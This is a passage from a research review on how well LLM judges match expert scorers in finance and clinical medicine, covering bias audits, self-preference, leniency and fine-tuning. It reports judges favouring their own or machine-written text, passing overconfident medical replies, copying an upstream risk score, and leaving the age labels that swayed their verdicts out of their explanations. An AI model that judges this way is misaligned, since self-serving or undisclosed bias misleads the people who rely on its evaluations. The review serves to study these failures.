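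Some judges were much more lenient than others. Across all five texts, Claude's scores were 0.24 points above the experts' and GPT-5.1's were 0.27 above, compared with 0.67 for Grok and 0.68 for Gemini. GPT-5.1's score for its own text looked harsh compared with the other judges' scores, but it was within 0.01 of the experts' score. A company that relied only on deviation from the judges' consensus might have raised that score and made it less accurate.

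The study's only reported measure of how closely the experts agreed is the standard deviation of their total scores, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.88. A judge that scores 0.46 points above the experts' average is therefore well within the range of individual experts. The difference matters more when a company uses a fixed threshold. If a text needs a score of 8.5 to pass, two of the five texts would pass based on the experts' average scores and four would pass based on the judges'.

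### What the transaction data test

Wang and colleagues also used worldwide transaction data from 2021 to 2024. For each of the 39 merchant categories the models had named, they combined rates of fraud, chargebacks, refunds and similar problems into one risk score. They then checked whether the categories that each model placed at higher risk levels also had higher scores.

The rank correlations were 0.77 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini, 0.61 for Grok and 0.56 for GPT-5.1. Perplexity's correlation of 0.49 was not statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only 15 categories, so the differences between the models are uncertain. The 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for Claude and 0.1 to 0.8 for GPT-5.1.

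These correlations test the models as authors by measuring whether each text ranked merchant categories correctly by risk. They do not use the judges' scores, so they cannot show whether any particular verdict was correct.

Testing the judges means checking whether the texts they scored higher also had the more accurate risk order, but there are only five texts to compare. The judges and the experts both ranked GPT-5.1's text second, but it ranked fourth when checked against the transaction data. The other four texts stayed in the same relative order. The rank correlation between the judges' ranking and the ranking by accuracy is 0.70, and a random ordering of five texts would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

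Wang and colleagues conclude from their data that their framework captures genuine quality, but five texts are too few to establish that. GPT-5.1's text may have been clear and complete even though it ranked the risks less accurately, or the judges and experts may have overrated it for the same reasons. Some models also put categories with low recorded risk at the highest level, which is a serious mistake in practice. Even so, no judge gave any text a total score below 7.88.

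The models are newer than the transactions, so their training data may have included descriptions of fraud in those years. The correlations therefore do not show that the models can predict future risk. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 papers on LLMs in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, which is the use of information from after the test period. They also warn that an evaluation that rewards fluent stories may measure persuasion rather than knowledge, which is a risk for any rubric that gives marks for clarity and polish.

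A stronger test would record a judge's verdicts on individual merchants and compare them with what happened later. But a payments company would see results only for the merchants it accepted, so it could not check whether the judge was right about those it rejected.

### Grading against weighted criteria

Judges may do better with specific criteria than with broad qualities such as accuracy. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 professionals to write 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones, each with 10 to 30 criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, yes or no. Every criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for faults, and the score is:

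score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of all positive weights

One question is how a bank can keep enough liquid assets to satisfy its regulator during a market shock without being forced to sell assets. The criteria include defining the liquidity ratio correctly (+10), giving at least three numerical warning signs (+10) and recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance (+7).

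Suppose a rubric's only positive criteria were four worth +10 and three worth +7, for a total of 61. An answer that met two of each would score 34/61, or 0.56. If it also contained a fault weighted −10, its score would fall to 24/61, or 0.39. One wrong verdict on a +10 criterion would change the score by 0.16.

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three LLMs grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions:

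| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. The results combine finance and law, so they don't show whether a judge is better in one than the other. Kappa counts every criterion equally, so a judge that made most of its mistakes on the +10 criteria would distort the scores more than its kappa suggests.

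The experts agreed with each other only moderately, although the criteria were supposed to be objective. In a separate check, experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. People can agree that an answer should recommend secured borrowing but disagree about whether a vague sentence recommends it.

### Favouring one provider's answers

A lenient judge can still rank models correctly if it is equally lenient to all of them, but the ranking suffers if it favors some over others. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from NVIDIA, measured this favoritism using reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 on tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. One finance task asked for an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets.

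Professionals and judges marked whether each report met each criterion. For each author, the researchers subtracted the share of criteria that the professionals marked as met from the share that the judge did. The bias index is the largest of these three differences minus the smallest. These are the results for four judges, in percentage points:

| Judge | o3's reports | DeepSeek R1's reports | Grok 4's reports | Bias index |
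|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| o3 (low reasoning effort) | +3.8 | +1.5 | +2.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (no extended reasoning) | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 was lenient, but almost equally so towards the reports of all three models. GPT-4.1 nano was far stricter with o3's reports than with the others, even though OpenAI makes both nano and o3, so a judge does not always favour its own provider's models. o3 was most lenient towards its own reports, but Grok 4 was more lenient towards DeepSeek's than towards its own.

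A judge can have a low bias index and still be inaccurate. One small Nemotron model had an index of only 3.5, but the share of criteria it marked as met was 26 to 30 points lower than the professionals' share. More reasoning did not reliably lower the index. For gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.6 at low reasoning effort to 3.0 at high effort.

The judges were also weaker in finance than in some other fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall macro F1 (79.2%), reached 87.3% in physics and 71.9% in finance. No judge exceeded 73.4% in finance. When two more professionals re-marked part of the dataset, the annotators agreed very closely (kappa of 0.912 across the four fields), so the weaker results were not due to criteria too vague to apply consistently. The favourable comparison in *PRBench* is therefore partly due to how often its experts disagreed.

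### Can a judge mark what it cannot solve?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested judges on questions with definite answers. Working with experts, they wrote 160 business and finance questions, spending about an hour on each. One is about a company's two-year phone lease, for which it pays $3,000 on 1 April 2023 and $9,000 in each of the next two years. The expense for 2023 is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total. A judge that confuses this expense with the $3,000 payment would mark the correct answer wrong.

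The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers from six models. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers then compared the judges with the analysts, separating the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. These are three judges' kappas:

| Judge | Questions it solved, no reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Questions it failed, its own answer as reference | Questions it failed, human-written reference |
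|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a reference answer, these judges were poor at marking questions they could not solve. Yi 1.5 34B was an exception, as it was about equally poor on the questions it had solved (0.23) and those it had failed (0.26). Giving the judges their own answers as a reference helped little, since those answers were wrong. They did much better with a correct reference, so they could often recognise a right answer that they could not have produced. Similarly, the model that did poorly on the Thai exam ranked essays well when its prompt included the official answer.

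A judge's overall kappa can hide weaker agreement within groups of questions. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa on all the questions was 0.48, higher than on either group alone. This can happen because most answers to easy questions are right and most answers to hard ones are wrong, so a judge can gain agreement by telling easy questions from hard ones, even if it is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones within each group.

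The reference answers given to a judge have to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of MT-Bench's 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. Reference quality can matter more than the choice of judge, since the small Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o with model-written ones.

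Newer models can solve more of the questions than these older judges, but they could still show the same weakness on questions that are too hard for them. Reference answers also suit accounting problems better than investment advice, where several recommendations may be reasonable and no correct answer has been written in advance.

### Money laundering, compliance, credit and advice

Of the 2026 studies, *Who Makes the Decision?* came closest to live financial work. It examined a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, in which an LLM judge saw evidence about a transaction and a risk score from another part of the system. The researchers kept the evidence for 120 cases the same and changed only the score, from 0.1 to 0.9. The judge followed the score when the evidence consisted of anonymous data features, as in the system's normal use, and even when readable evidence contradicted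 the score.

A bank could easily mistake this copying for independent confirmation, because the judge and the risk model would agree on most cases. Asking the judge for a verdict before showing it the score would prevent the copying. However, the score reached the final decision through the system's other rules, which also use it.

*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) proposes a safer role for LLM judges, in which a panel of them checks a new model or prompt before release and human investigators keep the final decision. The developers would choose judges by how well they match investigators' scores and decisions to escalate a case, and would also look for types of case on which a judge fails.

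Published comparisons of LLM judges with human scorers can be very small. *EADC* (2026), a compliance benchmark, compared its judge's scores with human scores on 36 responses, and the judge's were only 0.0264 points higher on average. However, scores that are too high and too low can cancel out in an average, and a sample of 36 cannot rule out occasional serious mistakes.

Many related studies do not compare model output with expert judgments. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a money-laundering study that called its model's explanations "analyst-style" but reported no comparison with human analysts. Another project ran 500 credit-card fraud investigations and measured whether the system recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently, but not whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

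No public study from 2026 appears to compare an LLM judge with loan officers or licensed advisers on credit decisions or personal financial advice. The nearest evidence on advice is PRBench, where 26% of the finance questions are ones a non-expert would ask. Its judges checked whether answers met the experts' criteria, and nobody tracked what happened to people who took the advice.

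## Bias audits: changing order, length and authorship, and replacing the expert panel

Earlier LLM judges were best known for changing their verdict when two answers swapped places, but the leading judges of 2026 rarely do this. Padding, emotional wording and fake citations still affect them. The most detailed medical audit tested six open-weight judges at a German hospital. The judges reversed 17% to 34% of their choices when the order of the answers changed, and replacing the clinicians with a judge changed more than half of the scores. Studies conflict on whether judges favour their own text, and almost none test whether a patient's or borrower's characteristics affect the verdict.

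### How a bias audit works

An agreement study can show that a judge differs from experts, but it often can't show why. A bias audit changes one feature that should not affect the verdict, keeps everything else the same and counts how many verdicts change.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built the best-known collection of such tests, called CALM, and ran it on six judges from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It covers twelve biases:

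| Bias | What the test changes |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the two answers |
| Verbosity | The length of the worse answer, without adding content |
| Compassion fade | The labels on the answers, from anonymous to well-known models' names |
| Bandwagon | A note claims that most people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | A note adds something irrelevant, such as an assistant's love of pasta |
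| Fallacy oversight | The reasoning behind a correct result now contains an error |
| Authority | An answer gains a fake citation |
| Sentiment | An answer takes on an emotional tone |
| Diversity | A note gives the supposed author's identity, such as "female" or "refugee" |
| Chain of thought | The prompt asks the judge to reason step by step first |
| Self-enhancement | The judge scores its own answer |
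| Refinement awareness | The judge learns that an answer is a revised version |

A judge may also change its verdict by chance when it reads the same prompt twice. CALM therefore records a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same on a repeat, and a robustness rate, the share that stay the same after the change. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other:

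excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

In CALM's results, ChatGPT kept 90.6% of its verdicts when it judged the same answers again in the same order, but only 56.6% when the answers swapped places. The difference is 34 percentage points, so the order changed about a third of its verdicts, beyond those that would have changed by chance.

Lukassen and his co-authors reran nine of the twelve tests in October 2026 and corrected two weaknesses in the design. CALM had always shown the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. It had also padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalised padding would have seemed unaffected, because it would have rejected that answer anyway. The new version adds padding and citations to the better answer as well.

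The judges tested included eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. A fake citation on the worse answer raised the typical accuracy of these models from 66% to 81%, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. The citation made the models less likely to choose whichever answer carried it, so a test that added it only to the worse answer would have made this bias look like an improvement.

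Auditors have to decide whether a feature should affect a verdict. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions of the answers and may also have made them less clear. An audit cannot fully separate bias from a reasonable reaction to worse writing unless people also judge the same rewritten answers.

### Order and length in newer judges

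Five of the judges in the October 2026 tests were current LLMs: two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o in the same test. All five marked down a better answer when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. They reacted to emotional tone and fake citations at least as strongly as the older models did.

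Cheaper judges can reintroduce old biases. The eight typed decision models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, but all of them had a position bias. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. A note claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for the two models built on it. An organisation that moves to a cheaper version of the same model therefore has to repeat its audit.

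The direction of verbosity bias also depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, most of them from 2025, on 50 pairs in which one answer was longer than the other but added no facts. The verbosity score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A similar score measures the preference for answers with markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) over plain text with the same content. The last two columns give accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

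| Judge | Longer over shorter | Formatted over plain | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, so it may be close to neutral. Even so, deducting points for length might suit Llama but would be wrong for Claude. All five judges favoured longer answers when the length was useful. They preferred a complete answer to the same answer cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of pairs.

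Formatting had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama, or four of the five. Two people who read 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A judge could therefore prefer a discharge summary with bullet points to an equally good one in plain paragraphs.

### Why asking in both orders can lower accuracy

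The usual fix for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and to record a tie if the verdicts differ. In Soumik's comparison of nine fixes, this raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar it lowered accuracy for all five judges, and the drop was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. LLMBar always has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. If a judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, the result is a tie, whereas a single verdict in a random order would be right half the time. The score therefore falls even though the judge is no worse at telling the answers apart. A tie can be useful if it sends the pair to an expert, but it does harm if the next step treats a dangerous answer and a safe one as equally good.

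The effects of other fixes depended on the model and the test. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its LLMBar accuracy from 74% to 87%. Combining step-by-step reasoning with a rubric and judging the answers in both orders gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% agreement on MT-Bench, the highest of any set-up. The same combination lowered Llama's LLMBar accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

### The German hospital audit

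These tests used general questions. Pakull and colleagues audited judges on clinical texts in German, using four datasets from one university hospital that clinicians had already rated:

| Texts | Format | Experts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, 7 criteria | 3 or 4 clinicians | 105 summaries |
| Summaries of nursing records | Pointwise, 10 criteria | At least 4 raters | 97 summaries |
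| Human-written and model-written discharge summaries | Pairwise, 5 criteria | 4 clinicians | 35 pairs |
| Letters explaining a tumour board's findings to patients | Pass-or-fail | 2 oncologists | 710 sections |

The AI-written summaries came from Qwen3-235B, and the letters came from Llama 3.3 70B. A section of a letter counted as faulty if either oncologist marked a major or critical error in it.

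The six judges were two versions of Qwen3-235B, one with extended reasoning and one without, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B, Magistral Small and MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training. The researchers tried four set-ups:

- a plain prompt with the criteria as the clinicians had seen them
- the same criteria with the detailed rules from the clinicians' training material
- a prompt with example judgements
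- a majority vote of three judges

No set-up was reliable in all three formats. On the nursing summaries, most judges' average error was about the same as the clinicians' (0.82 points on a five-point scale). On the report summaries, every judge had a larger average error than the clinicians' 0.53 points, and the conciseness scores were off by 1.05 to 1.40 points. Agreement was lowest on the discharge summaries, where the judges' overall AC1 was between 0.20 and 0.50.

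On the patient letters, judges caught between 13% of serious errors (MedGemma) and 90% (Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning), both with the detailed rules. Qwen's AC1 in that set-up was the lowest of all, at 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84, because it also raised many false alarms, so a hospital choosing by AC1 would have rejected the judge that caught the most errors.

#### Order and preference for model-written text

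When the two discharge summaries in a pair were swapped, between 17% (Qwen3-235B with reasoning) and 34% (MedGemma) of verdicts reversed. These rates include reversals that would have happened on a simple repeat, so they are not directly comparable with the results for the newest judges, which reversed at most 6 points more often after a swap than on a repeat. One of those newer judges, Qwen3.8-27B, is about the same size as MedGemma, so a hospital might now find a steadier model that it can run itself, though it would still have to test that model on its own summaries.

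Pakull and colleagues also conclude that all six judges preferred model-written text. When the order of the summaries changed, MedGemma switched to the model's summary in 32% of cases and to the human's in 2%. The other judges also switched to the model's summary more often than to the human's.

This comparison may measure position bias. A judge that always picks the first summary would choose the human-written one when it comes first and the model-written one after the swap, which would look like a switch towards the model. The paper's description suggests that the researchers counted switches from the human-first order to the reverse. Every judge was also less accurate when the human-written summary came second, as a bias towards the first summary would produce. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%.

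The overall choices are better evidence. Clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. With example judgements in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%. This is a large shift towards the model-written summaries, but random mistakes also move results towards an even split. A judge that followed the clinicians in about 40% of comparisons and guessed at random in the others would produce nearly the same shares.

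Guessing explains MedGemma's results less well. Averaged over both orders, it was right 42% of the time, slightly below the 46% to 50% that guessing would achieve, depending on whether tied pairs count. This suggests a real preference for model-written text, but 35 pairs are too few to establish one.

#### Where the clinicians were unanimous

Pakull and colleagues grouped the texts by how many clinicians had given the same rating. In the pointwise format, the judges' ratings diverged most from the clinicians' where all the clinicians agreed. If this holds more widely, LLM judges differ most from experts on the cases that seem clearest to the experts.

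This result comes partly from the measure used, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of ratings as distributions. If four clinicians all give a summary 4 and the judge gives it 5, the ratings do not overlap. If the clinicians give it 3, 4, 4 and 5, the judge's 5 matches one of theirs, which lowers the divergence. The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller where the clinicians agreed. The divergence therefore shows that judges often missed the exact rating in those cases, but not that they missed it by more.

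In the pairwise comparisons, however, the judges almost never declared a tie, so they differed most from the clinicians when the clinicians disagreed among themselves.

#### Prompts and repeated runs

Giving the judges the detailed rules increased every model's average scoring error. Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules replace the meaning a model already attaches to a word such as "thorough", while examples refine it, but they did not test this explanation. Example judgements improved all six models' accuracy on the discharge summaries. But on the patient letters, the examples raised the share of errors caught by 17 points for Qwen3-Next and lowered it by 15 points for Qwen3-235B without reasoning. No prompt improved results in all three formats for any model, and the three-judge vote had no measurable benefit.

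More reasoning did not consistently help either. With the detailed rules, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B caught 62% of the serious errors, while the non-reasoning version caught 90%, although the reasoning version raised fewer false alarms overall.

The researchers ran each judgement three times with different random seeds, which control the randomness in a model's output. Qwen3-235B without reasoning was among the most consistent judges when scoring summaries but the least consistent when checking letters, where its runs disagreed on about 10% of sections. Gpt-oss-120b was the most consistent on letters, with disagreement on 6.5% of sections, but its scores varied much more. A repeat test in one format therefore does not show that a judge is consistent in another.

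### Replacing the clinicians' verdicts

Pakull and colleagues tested what would change if a hospital used the judge instead of its experts, which agreement statistics do not show. They chose a well-performing judge for each format, replaced the panel's verdicts with the judge's and counted the differences.

| Format | Judge and prompt | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 57.2% of rating categories changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
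| Pairwise | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Pass-or-fail | Qwen3-235B with detailed rules | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

The 57.2% includes changes of a single point, and the analysis doesn't report how many ratings would change if one clinician replaced the panel, though many would. The direction of the changes is more worrying. On the report summaries, the judge's scores were 1.31 points higher than the clinicians' for conciseness and 0.66 higher for accuracy, but 0.48 lower for thoroughness. A developer who followed the judge's scores might overlook factual errors and would make the summaries longer, although the clinicians already rated them less concise than the judge did.

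A fixed correction for each criterion would not solve this, because the judge overrated usefulness by 0.54 points on the report summaries and underrated it by 0.21 on the nursing summaries.

In the pairwise format, the judge changed the winner most often on clinical utility (54.3%) and least often when asked which summary seemed human-written (22.9%). Human-written summaries still won most comparisons, but their lead shrank from 77 points to 33. A benchmark could therefore have the right winner and still make a model look much closer to clinicians than it is.

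The 10% miss rate is probably an underestimate, because the researchers measured it on the same letters they used to choose the set-up that caught the most errors. Even if the rate held for new letters, about one serious error in ten would reach a patient unless someone read the sections the judge had passed.

The audit covers one hospital and no closed commercial models. The researchers ran some of the larger models in compressed form, which may have affected the verdicts. Each format used different texts, so the poor pairwise results may be due to the discharge summaries as much as to the pairwise format.

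### Do judges favour their own text?

Evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges favor their own answers. In CALM's 2024 tests, five of the six judges scored their own answers higher than other models did. GPT-4-Turbo scored its own 9% higher, while ChatGPT, the exception, scored its own 17% lower. In the Visa study, Gemini and Grok overrated their own texts but GPT-5.1 did not. GPT-5.5 overrated its own answers to physicians' questions, but GRAND-ROUNDS, another medical study, found no self-preference.

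Some of the conflict comes from general leniency, since a judge that gives everyone high scores will also give itself high scores. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026) separates leniency from self-preference. The study took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had four models reply. The same four models then judged whether each reply handled the missing information appropriately, for example by asking a question or expressing uncertainty. The table gives the share of each model's replies that passed, and the gaps in percentage points.

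| Model | Judging its own replies | Other three judges, same replies | Gap | Gap adjusted for leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 70% | +16 | +11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 67% | +5 | +11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74% | 79% | −5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 92% | +2 | −2 |

GPT-5.5 also passed the other models' replies about 5 points more often than the remaining judges did. Subtracting this from its 16-point gap leaves 11 points. Grok's adjusted gap is positive because, although it seems strict with its own replies in the raw figures, it was even stricter with the other models' replies.

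Four judges can be paired with four models as their "own" in 24 ways. The real pairing showed the strongest self-preference of all 24, which gives a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with so few models. For GPT-5.5 alone, the effect was not statistically significant, but it could still change a ranking. GPT-5.5 came second when it judged its own replies, marking 14% as overconfident, and third when the other three judges did, with 30% marked overconfident.

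A larger German study found a similar result, but probably for a different reason. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models fill in the missing term in 3,800 sentences from medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges, including the same five models, marked the answers. Four of the five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family.

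The comparison does not adjust for each judge's general leniency, which may explain part of the gaps. A preference for a certain prose style cannot explain much, because the answers were only a word or a short term. A more likely cause is that the same error that leads a model to give a wrong answer also leads it to mark that answer correct. This would match the finance results, where judges did poorly at marking questions they could not solve. Here, though, the judges could see a reference answer, which should have corrected some of those mistakes.

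The German hospital audit suggests another cause. Qwen3-235B had written the model's discharge summaries, but some other judges switched to those summaries more often than Qwen did. Pakull and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to a shared preference for features typical of machine-written prose rather than to a model recognising its own work. Position bias may have inflated the number of switches, and the researchers did not vary the prose itself. To test the explanation directly, researchers could have a model rewrite the clinicians' summaries in its own style without changing any facts, then check whether the judges' verdicts changed.

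Using a judge from a different company helps if models favour their own answers or repeat their own mistakes, but not if all the available judges favour the same machine-like prose. In that case, any comparison between human and machine texts will be biased towards the machine texts.

### Leniency towards overconfidence, and judges that never abstain

The missing-information study also compared the judges with two independent clinicians on 50 of the replies. The clinicians found an appropriate response in 52% and 70% of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 84%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 80%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 72% and Grok 4.3 in 66%. The gap with the stricter clinician was statistically significant for all four judges, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

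All four judges passed the same 31 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those as overconfident. If the judges were checking a chatbot for patients, they would all pass some replies that a careful doctor would stop.

Some of the test material was poor. The 50 replies came from 33 shortened messages, of which 24 broke off in the middle of a word and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks where uncertainty mattered little. On the clinical messages that had lost necessary information, the judges were more lenient than the human majority by 29 points instead of 21. But the study's author decided which messages belonged in that group and was also one of the three human raters.

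LLM judges also rarely abstain. In the German flashcard study, both physicians and judges could choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.5% of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained.

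Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.69, almost the same as a single physician's 0.71 with the majority of the others. But when a physician abstains, the hospital knows that someone else should look at the answer, whereas it gets no such warning when the judge gives a confident wrong verdict.

More abstentions would not necessarily help. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained most often, on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, and agreed least with the physicians. Neither model's abstention rate rose steadily with difficulty, as the physicians' did. Philipp and colleagues did not measure whether a judge abstains on the answers it would otherwise get wrong, but they recommend testing this.

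### The author's identity and the patient's

A judge's verdict on a text should not depend on who wrote it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They labelled one text in each pair as written by an old author and the other by a young one, then swapped the labels. They did the same for gender, ethnicity, education and other details.

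The judges tended to prefer the supposedly older author. On the stories, swapping the age labels changed how often the judge chose the first text by 8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 29 for Claude 3 Haiku. Reading only the judges' explanations would almost never have uncovered this effect. None of the six judges mentioned age when explaining its verdicts on the stories. On the factual questions, four never mentioned it and the other two did so in about 8% of explanations.

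Gender shifted choices by only −6 to +4 points, and ethnicity had small effects in both directions. Qwen3-235B referred to ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on the factual questions, but its choices shifted by only 3 points, so mentioning a label did not mean that it influenced the verdict. Education had a much larger effect, shifting Qwen's choices on the stories by 74 points towards the "educated" author.

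These shifts are net figures. If a label moved ten verdicts towards women and ten towards men, the net shift would be zero, so a small average effect of gender does not prove that gender never changed a verdict.

Adding a note can also change verdicts, whatever the note contains. In CALM's 2024 tests, most judges were sensitive to notes describing the author as female or a refugee. In 2026, Lukassen and colleagues added a control note reading "software engineer". Among the typed decision models, the identity notes changed no more verdicts than this neutral one. The judges in the earlier tests may therefore have reacted to an extra sentence rather than to a group. The 2026 result doesn't prove that these models treat groups fairly, since people's identities usually show through names or dialect rather than a label.

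All these tests vary the supposed author of general questions, stories or chatbot answers. In medicine, law and finance, the person the text is about usually matters more than its author. No public audit appears to have changed a patient's, litigant's or borrower's characteristics and measured the effect on an LLM judge's verdict. A judge could treat all authors equally and still be more willing to accept a dismissive letter about an elderly patient, or a harsh credit assessment of someone with a foreign-sounding name.

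A bias test that changes one personal detail is harder to design in medicine than in lending. Changing only the name on a loan assessment leaves the applicant's finances the same, so any consistent change in the score would be a sign of bias. Changing a patient's age from 40 to 80 can make a safe dose dangerous, and a good judge should then change its verdict. Clinicians would first have to identify cases where the changed detail makes no medical difference.

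## Experiments in making judges agree better with experts

Training a judge on a small number of expert scores has produced the clearest gains so far, but the judge also learns the experts' leniency. Splitting an answer into parts, or marking which parts of a model answer earn credit, helped some judges and made others worse. Adding more judges usually helps less than you would expect from their number, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes.

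### Training on physicians' scores

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Most of the scores came from seven published studies. The collection, called GRAND-ROUNDS, covers six tasks, and the researchers tested judges on five of them.

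Eight untuned models first graded with the same rubrics that the physicians had used. None agreed with the physicians as closely as the physicians agreed with each other on all five tasks. The direction of the models' errors also varied. Of the three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 was the harshest on published case conferences, where it gave 71% of the available marks on average and the physicians gave 88%. On emergency cases it was the most lenient, giving 82% compared with the physicians' 78%. A correction based on one task would therefore have made its scores less accurate on the other.

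The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, by training it further on physicians' scores, and called the result PrecepTron. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of much smaller matrices alongside each large one. At rank 16, the setting they chose, the pair for a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix would contain 160,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in the full matrix. Adjusting so few numbers makes the model less likely to memorise a small training set or lose what it learned in earlier training.

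The researchers used between 2 and 46 cases from each task for training and tested the judge on different cases. The table shows how often each judge's score differed from the physicians' score by at most one point on the 0-to-5 diagnosis scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics.

| Task | Qwen3-32B, untuned | PrecepTron | Best of three leading models | Physicians with each other |
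|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published case conferences | 82% | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 46% | 61% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 67% |
| Management decisions | 72% | 80% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 76% | 81% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 77% |
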